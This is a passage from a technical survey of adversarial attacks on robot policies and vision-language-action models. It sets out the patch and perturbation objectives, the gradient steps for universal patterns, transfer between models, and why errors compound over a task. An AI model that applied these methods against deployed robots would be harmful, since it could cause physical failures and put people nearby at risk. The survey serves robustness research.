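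In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra signal helps. They attacked π0.5, a flow-matching VLA model, on a simulated manipulation task and recomputed the perturbation each time the policy looked at the scene. Their objective combined how far the perturbation moved the next five actions the robot would carry out with a path term, which measured how much it disturbed the velocity at every step. The path term gained weight once those actions had moved far enough. For comparison, they ran the same attack without the path term, using 40 updates per image in both cases. The table shows how far each attack lowered the success rate, in percentage points.

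| Limit per pixel | End point only | End point and path |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 98 | 98 |
| 2/255 | 87 | 91 |
| 1/255 | 17 | 38 |

The path term matters mainly when the budget is very small. At 3/255, both attacks made nearly every attempt fail, although the combined attack displaced the actions by 36 percent more. On two other tasks at 1/255, neither attack lowered success by more than 5 points. The researchers present their results as evidence about one policy in simulation. The gap at 1/255 comes from only eight random seeds with three attempts each.

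Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked π0 and π0.5 with even less computation by disturbing only the first velocity. The path starts from pure noise, which the attacker can generate directly, so each update needs only one step. They optimized one fixed patch covering about 2 percent of the image from π0's wrist camera. It made the policy fail 99.8 percent of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 13.2 percent for a patch optimized against the end point and 3.7 percent for a random patch. π0.5 required a patch with four times the area.

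Targeting any one of the first six of ten steps worked almost equally well, while targeting any of the last four had almost no effect. An error at the start passes through every later step. When Tae and Lee gave the policy the patched image at only one early step and the clean image at the others, the disturbance shrank and then grew about threefold.

Targeting several early steps together made the patch weaker. With the first three steps, the average fell to 77.5 percent. The gradient for the whole window is the sum of the gradients for its steps, which partly conflict. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about -0.35, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. Summed over all ten steps, the gradient was only 45 percent as long as it would have been if they had all pointed the same way. The researchers then removed the conflicting part of each gradient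 before adding them. This brought the attacks on three and five steps back to 100 percent, which supports their explanation, but over all ten steps it raised the rate only from 14.9 to 30.9 percent.

This result contradicts the late-step shortcut for diffusion policies and seems at odds with the benefit that Pan and colleagues found in using the whole path. Differences between the attacks could explain this. Pan and colleagues could change every pixel for each new observation, and their end-point term discouraged disturbances that cancel out. Tae and Lee had a harder search because they needed one small patch that worked on hundreds of images. An end-point attack was highly effective in Pan and colleagues' setting at 3/255 but weak in Tae and Lee's. The best steps to attack therefore seem to depend on the budget as well as the policy.

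In five recorded attempts with the wrist-camera patch, the gripper closed after an average of 3.8 control steps, compared with about 46 without the patch. The arm then kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimeters. A demonstrator asked to pick up a bowl would be unlikely to do this. Yet the normalized action discrepancy, measured from the policy's clean action, averaged only 8.5 percent, another case of a modest score despite very strange behavior.

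### VLA models with discretized actions

OpenVLA divides the range of each action component into 256 equal bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Wang and colleagues point out that neighboring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the prediction by one bin has almost no effect on the robot. The usual classification loss doesn't reflect the size of the shift, because it depends only on the probability of the correct bin.

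Suppose the correct bin is number 128, and an attack moves 90 percent of the probability from there to bin 129. The classification loss rises by the same amount as if the 90 percent had gone to bin 256, even though the move to bin 129 is harmless and the move to bin 256 sends the component to its limit.

Wang and colleagues solve this by turning the probabilities into an average position. If $p_b$ is the probability of bin $b$, then

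$$y_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{b=1}^{256} p_b\,\frac{b}{256}, \qquad \min_\delta \sum_{i \in I} \big(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

where $y_{\text{far}}$ is whichever end of the range is farther from the demonstrator's value, and $I$ is the set of components under attack. In the example, moving the probability to bin 129 gives an average of 0.504 and a squared distance of about 0.247 from the far end. Moving it to bin 256 gives 0.95 and 0.0025. The attack now strongly prefers the second change.

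The average doesn't always match the action, because the policy executes the most probable bin. If the correct bin has 51 percent of the probability and the farthest bin has 49 percent, the average moves almost halfway to the limit, but the robot still behaves normally. The attack has to shift slightly more probability to the farthest bin to change the action.

They also tried a loss based on direction. For the three components that move the hand, let $y$ be the demonstrator's movement and $\hat y$ the policy's. The attack minimizes

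$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat y \cdot y}{\|\hat y\|\,\|y\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat y - y\|}$$

The first term is lowest when the hand moves in the opposite direction, and the second rewards a large difference. The targeted attacks use the classification loss again, minimizing it for a chosen bin.

In simulation, the weighted loss and the ordinary classification loss both raised the failure rate from 23.5 percent to nearly 100, while a patch of random noise raised it only to 28.3 percent. Failure rates alone therefore give little reason to prefer the weighted loss. On the three movement components, the classification loss's discrepancy of 11.4 percent corresponds to an average error of roughly 15 to 29 bins, so the feared shift to only a neighboring bin apparently didn't happen.

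The weighted loss produced larger errors than the classification loss. When the attack aimed at a single movement component, both losses gave a failure rate of 99.8 percent, but the discrepancy was 14.1 percent with the classification loss and 21.0 percent with the weighted one. The choice of loss mattered more when Wang and colleagues computed the patch on a general version of OpenVLA and tested it on a version trained for other tasks. On one group of tasks, the failure rate was 56.4 percent with the classification loss and 100 percent with the weighted one.

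VQ-BeT, one of the five policy types that Kalra and colleagues studied, discretizes actions using learned codes, each of which stands for a pattern of movement over a whole action chunk. It predicts a coarse code and a finer one, then adds a small continuous correction. The attack maximizes the error in the codes and the correction together. Code numbers have no natural order, so a wrong coarse code can mean an entirely different movement, and the argument about harmless neighboring bins doesn't apply.

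### Attacking the image features

All of these policies first pass the image through an encoder, a network that turns pixels into a list of features. Chen and colleagues compared the features of 1,000 clean training images with those of the attacked versions. The perturbations changed the features far more than random noise did, and the researchers concluded that the attack works mainly by distorting the encoder's output, which the denoising network then uses as its description of the scene.

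An attacker can target the encoder directly and ignore how the policy produces actions. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, did this with OpenVLA. If $F(o)$ stands for the features that the language model receives, their attack maximizes

$$1 - \frac{F(o+\delta)\cdot F(o)}{\|F(o+\delta)\|\,\|F(o)\|}$$

which is zero when the two sets of features point the same way. The search starts from random noise, since this loss also has no gradient at the clean image. It requires the weights of the encoder but not those of the language model or the output stage. Zhang and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, although an attacker who knows only a policy's architecture could not carry it out. Many VLA models build on published encoders, so the assumption is plausible if the developer has left the encoder unchanged.

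With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and six updates per image, OpenVLA failed every attempt. At 2/255 with two updates, it failed 39 percent of attempts, compared with 23.5 percent without an attack. Restricting the changes to the tenth of the image with the highest encoder attention, which usually contained the robot's arm, made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues report 0.06 seconds per update for the feature attack, while one of Wang and colleagues' patches takes about 15 hours to compute for a single group of tasks. This comparison overstates the feature attack's advantage, because the attack must start again with every new image, while a patch is computed only once. At six updates per image, the feature attack could process about 150,000 images in 15 hours. It is much better for testing a policy quickly, but harder to use on a running robot because it adds roughly a third of a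 second of delay per image.

Changing the features isn't always enough to make a policy fail. Tae and Lee adapted a different feature-based attack to their wrist-camera patches. It broke only 25.3 percent of π0's tasks, even with four times the area of their own patch, and 1.5 percent of π0.5's. A large change in the features may not change the action if the output stage doesn't rely on what changed. Their own patch, which they optimized through the output stage, changed what the policy attended to. On one task, the patch received 28 to 33 percent of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image, compared with 1.7 percent for the same region without the patch.

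### Why some policy types seem to resist

In the February 2025 version of their study, Kalra and colleagues tested per-image attacks on the lifting task. Success rates under attack were 0.48 for plain behavior cloning, 0.25 for the diffusion policy and 0.08 for VQ-BeT. The researchers describe diffusion as the most robust type, but plain cloning did better on this task. In their later experiments with one fixed pattern for all images, plain cloning did worst, scoring 0.07 against 0.47 for diffusion and 0.41 for VQ-BeT.

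The result for plain cloning is especially odd because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every image could always choose the fixed pattern, so the per-image attack should do at least as much damage under the same limit. Differences between the trained policies may explain part of the gap. The fixed pattern may also do more damage because it pushes the arm the same way throughout the task, while separately optimized errors partly cancel out. Either way, 0.48 is a poor estimate of how well plain cloning would withstand a good attack.

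The most common explanation for apparent resistance is randomness. Kalra and colleagues suggest it for the energy-based policy, whose success rate on the lifting task fell only from 0.76 without an attack to 0.69 under the fixed pattern. They also argue that comparing many sampled actions gives this policy some redundancy. In the diffusion policy, the same false image influences every denoising step and so shifts the result consistently. These explanations are plausible, but the lifting task is the only real evidence for them, because the energy-based policy almost never completed the two harder tasks even without an attack. The objective used to attack this policy is also indirect, and a better one might have worked.

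Yin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that randomness does much to protect diffusion policies. The denoising steps remove noise from the action but take the image as given, so they cannot correct an error that enters through the image. In the experiments, the standard 100-step diffusion sampler, which ordinarily adds fresh noise at each step, was about as easy to steer as a faster one that ordinarily adds none. On the block-pushing task, the patches succeeded 98.5 and 99.0 percent of the time, respectively. This comparison is only suggestive, because the formal description of the method treats all the samplers as deterministic. Randomness can protect a policy when a defender averages its output over many noisy copies of the image, as in randomized smoothing, but noise in the action does not have this effect.

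The evidence that flow matching is robust came from a different kind of test. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) tested several VLA models under 17 disturbances, including image noise, blur, external forces and reworded instructions. π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 percent and π0-FAST by 5.1 percent. π0-FAST shares π0's vision-language model but predicts discretized actions, so only the 5.1 percent gap is much evidence about the output stage. Most of the disturbances were random or natural, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to optimized attacks. Tae and Lee's patch made the same model family fail nearly every task, and they argue that the family had seemed robust largely because attacks ignored how it generates actions.

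Attack results vary at least as much between tasks as between kinds of policy. Kalra and colleagues point out that lifting a cube tolerates sizable errors, but fitting a nut over a rod does not. Chen and colleagues tested diffusion policies on both tasks, and the untargeted per-image attack left the lifting policies with a success rate of 62 percent and the nut-fitting policies with 0 percent. A policy can therefore look robust because its task tolerates errors, even when the attack has changed its actions considerably.

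## Perturbations that work on many images and on unseen policies

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image may be too slow for a moving robot. A per-image attack like those of Kalra and colleagues runs 40 updates, and the arm may have moved before they finish.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance from recorded images and adds to every frame. This avoids most of the computation during the attack, since adding the pattern takes almost no time. A printed patch has to be universal because the attacker can't change it between frames.

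### Computing one pattern for every frame

The attacker needs recorded frames $o_i$ with the demonstrators' actions $a_i$, and looks for the pattern that raises the average loss over all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(o_i+\delta)),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ can be any of the losses from the previous section. A common way to solve the problem is a version of projected gradient descent:

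1. Start with a small random pattern $\delta$.
2. Draw a batch $B$ of recorded frames, add the same $\delta$ to each, and clip the pixels to the valid brightness range.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ for each frame, and average these gradients over the batch.
4. Move every pixel of $\delta$ by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the average, then clip $\delta$ to the budget:

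$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\tfrac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\delta L_i\Big)\Big)$$

5. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops rising.

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) describe the original algorithm for image classifiers in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, an earlier version of the study by Kalra and colleagues. By their account, the algorithm goes through the images and accumulates the smallest change needed to make the classifier mislabel each one. For targeted attacks, Patil, Kalra and colleagues computed the target actions once from the recorded trajectories, because the attacker cannot adjust the target while the robot is running.

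Averaging the gradients weakens the attack on any single frame, because a pixel that should brighten in one frame may need to darken in another. But the attack can still work when the frames agree only slightly. In the steering example, the best pattern for one image matched the signs of all 10,000 weights and turned the wheel by 9 degrees. If the effective weights change from frame to frame and a fixed pattern matches only 60 percent of the signs, 6,000 pixels push the wheel one way and 4,000 push it back. The net turn is still 1.8 degrees, 20 times the typical effect of random shifts. The turn is in the same direction in every frame, so it accumulates over the task.

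A pattern that works across many frames and tasks may not transfer to an unseen policy. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized the texture of a sphere with a 3-centimeter radius against two VLA models, π0 and the diffusion-based RDT, on 13 two-armed tasks. Without using gradients, they ran each task with the texture changed slightly in a random direction and again with the opposite change, then used the difference in results to estimate which direction was better. They also rotated, resized and recolored the texture during the search, because a moving wrist camera sees the sphere from changing positions. Average success rates fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percent. They optimized the texture against both models, so the result doesn't show how the sphere would affect a third.

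### Results for five policy types

The current version of the study by Kalra and colleagues tests fixed patterns on five types of policy and three simulated tasks from the Robomimic collection: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The perturbation budget is 16/256, and each condition has 150 rollouts. The diffusion policy's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.47 on Lift and from 0.97 to 0.00 on Can. On Square it fell to 0.01, compared with 0.96 under random noise.

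The earlier version used the same budget and the same number of rollouts, but some of its results on Lift were very different:

| Policy | Success under attack, earlier version | Success under attack, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Mixture | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Energy-based | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Diffusion | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With 150 rollouts, chance cannot explain a difference between 0.00 and 0.47. Something in the attack or the policies must have changed, so the apparent robustness of diffusion on Lift is not a stable property of the method. The conclusions also changed. One passage of the earlier version calls diffusion the most robust of the five types, while another ranks the energy-based policy above it. The energy-based policy is also the most robust on Lift in the current results.

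The energy-based policy's lead means little outside Lift. In the earlier version, its success rates without an attack were only 7 percent on Can and 3 percent on Square, so an attack could lower them by only a few points, and the policy looks robust if one compares only the size of the drops.

A fourth task, pushing a T-shaped block, was a fairer test because the energy-based policy scored 0.72 on it without an attack. Patil and colleagues give the policy's score under the pattern computed for it as 0.57 in their main results but 0.14 in their comparison of transferred patterns. If 0.14 is right, the policy is not robust on this task. Even 0.57 would not be evidence of robustness. It would mean the white-box attack was poor, because patterns computed for each of the other four policy types lowered the score further, to between 0.24 and 0.47.

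The earlier version reports that a budget of 4/256, a quarter of the main budget, still causes substantial losses for every policy type except the energy-based policy.

### Transfer between policy types

Kalra and colleagues found that patterns computed for one type of policy transferred weakly to other types on Lift but strongly on Can and Square, and that patterns computed for diffusion policies transferred best. The results in the earlier version are broadly similar. The table below shows that version's results for patterns computed for diffusion policies, with the success rate under random noise first and under the transferred pattern second.

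| Target policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 0.96 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.00 |
| Mixture | 0.84 → 0.22 | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.32 |

The noise column shows that noise alone accounts for more than half of the mixture policy's drop on Square from its unperturbed success rate of 82 percent. The rates for these three tasks are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 rollouts each, so differences below about 0.2 could be chance.

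Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Patterns from the other four types left the diffusion policy at 1.00 on Lift and at 0.94 or above on Square, but on Can, patterns from plain cloning and VQ-BeT each lowered it to 0.42. On Lift, the pattern from plain cloning reduced the mixture policy to zero but had almost no effect on the others.

Patil and colleagues also kept the type of policy fixed and changed its image encoder. They computed patterns on policies with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and applied them to policies with the 50-layer version. On Lift, the diffusion policy still succeeded every time, while the mixture policy's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.25. On Can, the diffusion policy's success rate fell from 0.875 to 0.30. They conclude that all the larger policies are highly vulnerable on the harder tasks, but VQ-BeT's success rate on Can was 0.70 with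 and without the pattern.

Patterns sometimes transferred between tasks too. A pattern made for Lift lowered success on Can by 40 percent for the mixture policy and 45 percent for the diffusion policy, but had no effect on VQ-BeT. On Square, it lowered success by 38.9 percent for the mixture policy, less than random noise did, and by less than 12 percent for the other two. An attacker therefore gains most from knowing the task, and often doesn't need to know the policy type if the task is delicate.

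### Attacking features that VLA models may share

VLA models produce actions in different ways, so a patch optimized against one model's output stage may not work on another. Several groups have tried to solve this problem by attacking the image features that enter the language model.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, call their version the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). The encoder divides an image into small tiles and produces a feature vector for each. Let $p_i$ and $p_i'$ be the vectors for tile $i$ without and with the patch, and let $w_j$ be the vector for word $j$ of the instruction. The attack maximizes a weighted sum of two losses:

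$$L_{\text{shift}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,p_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(p_i,p_j')/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big|$$

The first loss rises when a tile's new features are no longer more similar to its old features than to those of other tiles. The second loss measures how much the patch changes the match between parts of the image and words in the instruction. Like the feature attack by Zhang and colleagues, EDPA needs only the encoders' weights.

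Averaged over four groups of simulated tasks, a patch covering 5 percent of the image had these effects on failure rates:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a faster descendant of OpenVLA. It and π0 also have a wrist camera, and the researchers put a separate patch in each view. They made new patches for each model, so the results show that the method works on several models, but not that a single patch works on all of them. Fine-tuning OpenVLA's encoder on EDPA patches reduced the damage.

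Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tested transfer with an attack called UPA-RFAS, which computes a patch on OpenVLA alone and applies it to other models. The attack alternates between two steps. It first finds a small change to each image, within 2/255, that weakens the patch's effect, then improves the patch on the changed images. The researchers expect this to favor features that many models use, as adversarially trained classifiers do. Two other losses draw the language model's attention to the patch and move the patch's features toward phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from the real instruction.

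Their theoretical argument assumes that one model's features are roughly a linear function of the other's. If $\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the attacker's model, $\Delta g$ the change in the target, and $A$ the matrix that maps one set of features to the other, then

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits the error of the linear approximation. A linear fit explained about 65 percent of the variance in the target's features. That is a strong relationship, but the remaining 35 percent may make $\varepsilon$ large, and $\sigma_{\min}$ can be close to zero even when most directions match well. With $\sigma_{\min}=0.01$, $\|\Delta z\|=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the right side is negative and the guarantee is empty. The bound also stops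 at the features and doesn't show that the target's actions change.

A patch made on simulated recordings cut the average success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four task groups from 98.25 to 5.75 percent. The best earlier attack lowered it to 41.25 percent. For OFT models trained on only one task group each, the rate fell from 97 to 43.5 percent. A model fine-tuned from a public one may therefore keep much of its weakness to attacks, even when the fine-tuned weights are secret.

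On π0, which has a different architecture and training history, the success rate fell only from 92 to 86 percent. Xu and colleagues found that a random patch of the same size raised π0's failure rate by about 5 points, so the presence of an unfamiliar object in view may account for much of this drop. A patch made from real-robot recordings was slightly more effective, lowering π0's success rate to 83.5 percent.

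Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time and retested it on the OFT models, using a patch made from real-robot recordings. Under the full attack, the models' success rate was 61.5 percent. Without the losses that push the image features away from their clean values, it was 85.75 percent. Removing the inner search, the attention loss or the phrase loss raised the success rate by at most 2 points over the full attack, so most of the transfer came from disturbing the features.

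### The robot's view of its own arm

Patches against VLA models often look like robot arms, even when the attacker optimizes only for wrong actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders overfit to the arm because robot datasets are small and the arm takes up much of nearly every image. They attribute π0's better resistance to its early training on wrist-camera images, which are more varied. But π0 differs from OpenVLA in other ways that could explain the gap.

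Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that every VLA model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and they built their attack around this shared step. They optimize a patch to suppress the features of the real arm and to have features that resemble an arm itself. For the second goal, the optimization switches every five steps between two targets: words such as "robot" and "claw", and the average features of the real arm, which a segmentation model has cut out of the image.

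They computed the patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on eleven others. The table shows the average failure rate for each family, excluding the model used to compute the patch. The "action-error patch", the strongest of the earlier attacks, maximizes the error in the three movement components.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
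| Picture of a robot arm | 44.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Action-error patch | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

Across all eleven models, VLA-Hijack averaged 61.64 percent, against 37.53 percent for the action-error patch. When the researchers made patches from real-robot recordings and tested them on twelve simulated models, its lead widened to 63.68 percent against 21.02 percent for the best earlier attack. Results varied widely between model families. Most UniVLA models failed nearly as often as the OpenVLA models, while CronusVLA still succeeded in about four out of five attempts. Patches made on UniVLA models also transferred well to OpenVLA but poorly to CronusVLA.

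Fu and colleagues take the results with the picture of an arm as evidence that these models all rely on seeing the arm. In the tests with real-robot recordings, the plain picture beat every earlier optimized attack, but nearly all of its effect was on OpenVLA. On CronusVLA it did not beat noise by more than chance could explain, and on UniVLA it added about 3 points.

Their best evidence is that removing the suppression loss brought the attack on UniVLA close to the level of earlier methods. But this loss covers the whole image. It weights the tiles that receive the most attention three times as heavily as those that receive the least, and the researchers assume that the heavily weighted tiles show the arm. Removing the loss therefore also removes the general disturbance of the image features, the part that mattered most in UPA-RFAS. Giving every tile the same weight would test whether the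 arm itself matters.

### Why perturbations transfer

Kalra and colleagues do not establish why the perturbations transfer. Delicate tasks may fail under any disturbance, in which case a perturbation could transfer even if the two policies had nothing in common. Random noise is a weak test of this explanation because its effects on neighboring pixels tend to cancel in a network's first layers, while an optimized pattern has structure that survives.

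The weak energy-based policy provides a better control. It had learned almost nothing on Can, and its pattern there was optimized under the same budget as the others. That pattern left the mixture, diffusion and VQ-BeT policies with success rates of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.92, about the same as noise did, so an optimized pattern is not enough to cause failure on Can. On Square, the energy-based policy's pattern lowered the mixture policy's success rate from 0.36 to 0.10, so fragility may explain some of the transfer there. Turning a transferred pattern upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did in their human experiments, would be a cleaner control.

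Similar encoders explain the results on VLA models better than those on the smaller policies. UPA-RFAS worked far better on a descendant of OpenVLA than on π0, which has a different backbone. The smaller policies share the ResNet-18 design, but Patil and colleagues trained each encoder together with its policy, so the weights differ, and some patterns still worked on ResNet-50. These policies learned from demonstrations of the same task with the same robot and cameras, so they may rely on the same visual cues, including the arm, whatever their architecture. The partial transfer from Lift to Can fits this explanation, since the robot stays the same while the object changes.

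To separate these explanations, researchers could train one group of policies with the same frozen encoder on recordings of different robots, and another group with unrelated encoders on the same recordings, then see which group shares more weaknesses. To test the role of the arm, they could repaint it in the target's training images.

Recording the actions would also help show whether two policies rely on the same cue. If they do, a transferred pattern should push both arms in a similar direction. If the pattern merely disrupts the second policy, that policy's errors should have little relation to the first's.

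## From one wrong action to a failed or steered task

A robot needs tens or hundreds of actions to complete a task, and each action affects what the policy sees next. Let $x_t$ be the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $g$ the camera and $f$ the physics that turns one state into the next. Under attack,

$$o_t = g(x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t + \delta_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

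The perturbation $\delta_t$ changes only the image, but its effect on $x_{t+1}$ remains after the attacker removes the perturbation. If a wrong action leaves the gripper three centimeters to the left of every demonstrated path, the next image is unfamiliar to the policy even if nobody has altered it. The policy may then make another mistake and move further from the demonstrated paths, a process researchers call compounding error. ALVINN drifted toward the edge of the road in this way without any attacker.

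How much damage it does depends on whether the robot tends to return to its path. Suppose an attack pushes the hand 1 millimeter to the left at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $r$:

$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + 1\text{ mm}$$

If $r = 0.9$, the policy or the arm's own controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step, and the hand settles 10 millimeters off course. If $r = 1$, the pushes add up to 100 millimeters after 100 steps. If $r = 1.05$, the hand would be 2.6 meters off course after the same number of steps. These figures assume that every push goes in the same direction. If the pushes go left or right at random, the typical deviation with $r = 1$ is only 10 millimeters after 100 steps. A fixed pattern can therefore be very damaging, because it pushes steadily in one direction.

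### The classical bound and its premise

The classical analysis of cloning counts mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the observations that demonstrators themselves encounter. Each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the task has $T$ steps. The policy makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average along the demonstrator's path. A single mistake can cost at most $T$, because in the worst case the robot never recovers. The extra cost of using the policy instead of the demonstrator is therefore at most

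$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the general form as the expected number of mistakes times the largest loss one mistake can cause. They credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that the loss grows no faster than a power of the task length.

For an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, the bound is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. That is also the maximum total cost for the task, so the bound does not rule out complete failure by a policy that is right 99 percent of the time. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound falls to 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

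The bound describes the worst case, and the actual harm depends on how well the policy recovers from mistakes. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, a policy that recovers immediately from each mistake spends about 1 step in error on average. If it never recovers and mistakes are independent, 63 percent of attempts contain at least one mistake, and the average attempt spends about 37 steps in error.

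An attack breaks the premise that $\varepsilon$ is small. Developers measure $\varepsilon$ on clean images, but the attacked robot runs a different policy, $\pi_\theta(o+\delta)$, with its own error rate on the demonstrators' observations. If the perturbation causes a wrong action in 90 percent of scenes, the formula gives a bound of 9,000 on a cost that cannot exceed 100, which is true but guarantees nothing. Even one corrupted frame that always causes a mistake in an otherwise perfect policy gives $1 \times 100 = 100$, already the maximum cost. A low error rate on held-out demonstrations does not rule this out, because it is an average over ordinary images and the attacker looks for the worst ones.

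A perturbation that stays in view for the whole task can cause a wrong action at every step, so it doesn't depend on compounding. Compounding matters most when the attack is short, or when its budget is so small that each error would be harmless by itself.

### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes makes sense when a policy picks words or chess moves, but a steering angle almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so nearly every action counts as a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a simple learning problem, where a learner with $n$ noiseless examples can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, yet the probability of a mismatch remains 1. The classical bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for continuous control, even without an attacker.

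The results are worse when error is measured by its size. Simchowitz and colleagues consider tasks that look easy, where the physics is smooth, the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic, and any deviation dies out at a steady rate, both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator is in control. They construct a family of such tasks where every smooth, deterministic imitator does badly on at least one member. Its loss over $T$ steps of execution is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error that a good learner could achieve on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. Adding random noise to the policy doesn't help if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

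The proof rests on two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In both, the demonstrator moves only along one axis, so the recordings don't show how to respond to a deviation along the other. Let $k$ be the policy's response to such a deviation. With one choice of settings, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.4 + k$ in the first system and by $k - 0.9$ in the second. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between -1 and 1, so $k$ must be between -2.4 and -0.4 in the first system and between -0.1 and 1.9 in the second. No value works for both. The best compromise is $k = -0.25$, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and -1.15. A deviation of 0.001 then exceeds 1 in magnitude within 50 steps.

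In simulations of a nonlinear version, a cloned policy performed worse when run as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles down when nothing systematically disturbs it. For systems with unstable physics, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, that on some tasks the error can double at every step for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

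These theorems prove that such tasks exist, but not that lifting a cube is one of them, and they cover errors from limited data rather than attacks. An attacker makes the errors worse by choosing the size of the initial error and pushing in a direction where errors grow. The error a perturbation causes in one action is therefore a poor guide to how far the robot will end up from its path.

Many robot arms are in the safer category. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) points out that policies often output a target position for the hand, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. That controller makes deviations from the commanded path die out. An attack can still put the hand in the wrong place, but the physics won't amplify the error.

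Better demonstrations also help. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's movements in some recordings but store the action the demonstrator intended, so the training data include recoveries from small deviations. They prove that this prevents exponential error growth for smooth systems, even unstable ones. The method resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted road images. It should help a robot recover once an attack has stopped, but during the attack the policy would be computing its recovery from perturbed images.

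### Executing longer action chunks

A policy that predicts chunks of actions can execute one action or many before observing the scene again. The diffusion policies that Kalra and colleagues attacked predict 16 actions and normally execute eight. In an earlier version of their study, they varied the number executed while applying a universal perturbation to the lifting task. The policy became harder to attack as it executed more of each chunk. Their evidence is a plot for the easiest of their tasks, so the size of the benefit on delicate tasks is unknown.

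A policy that executes more actions per chunk processes fewer perturbed images, but this can reduce the damage only if processing each image itself makes errors grow. In an attempt lasting 200 steps, the policy processes 200 images if it executes one action per chunk and 13 if it executes all 16. With 13 images, each one determines up to 16 actions, so every action still comes from a perturbed image.

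The theory by Zhang and colleagues describes how this can happen. In a simplified version, a policy reacts badly to deviations, so that each look makes the current deviation five times larger. Between looks, the arm's controller shrinks the deviation by 10 percent per step. With $\ell$ actions executed per look, the deviation changes from one look to the next by a factor of

$$5 \times 0.9^{\ell}$$

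The factor is 2.15 for $\ell = 8$, so the error keeps growing, but it falls to 0.93 for $\ell = 16$, and the error dies out. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, so 38 steps would be enough even if each observation made the deviation 50 times larger.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in stable systems, executing sufficiently long chunks of actions keeps the error over the whole task within a fixed multiple of the policy's error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Predicting 16 actions but executing only the first doesn't give this guarantee. They also found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task, using policies that received exact positions instead of images.

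This work is about ordinary learning errors. It plausibly explains the result on the lifting task, but its guarantee scales with the error on the demonstrators' observations, which an attack raises. Long chunks can stop errors from compounding without removing the wrong actions that the perturbation causes directly.

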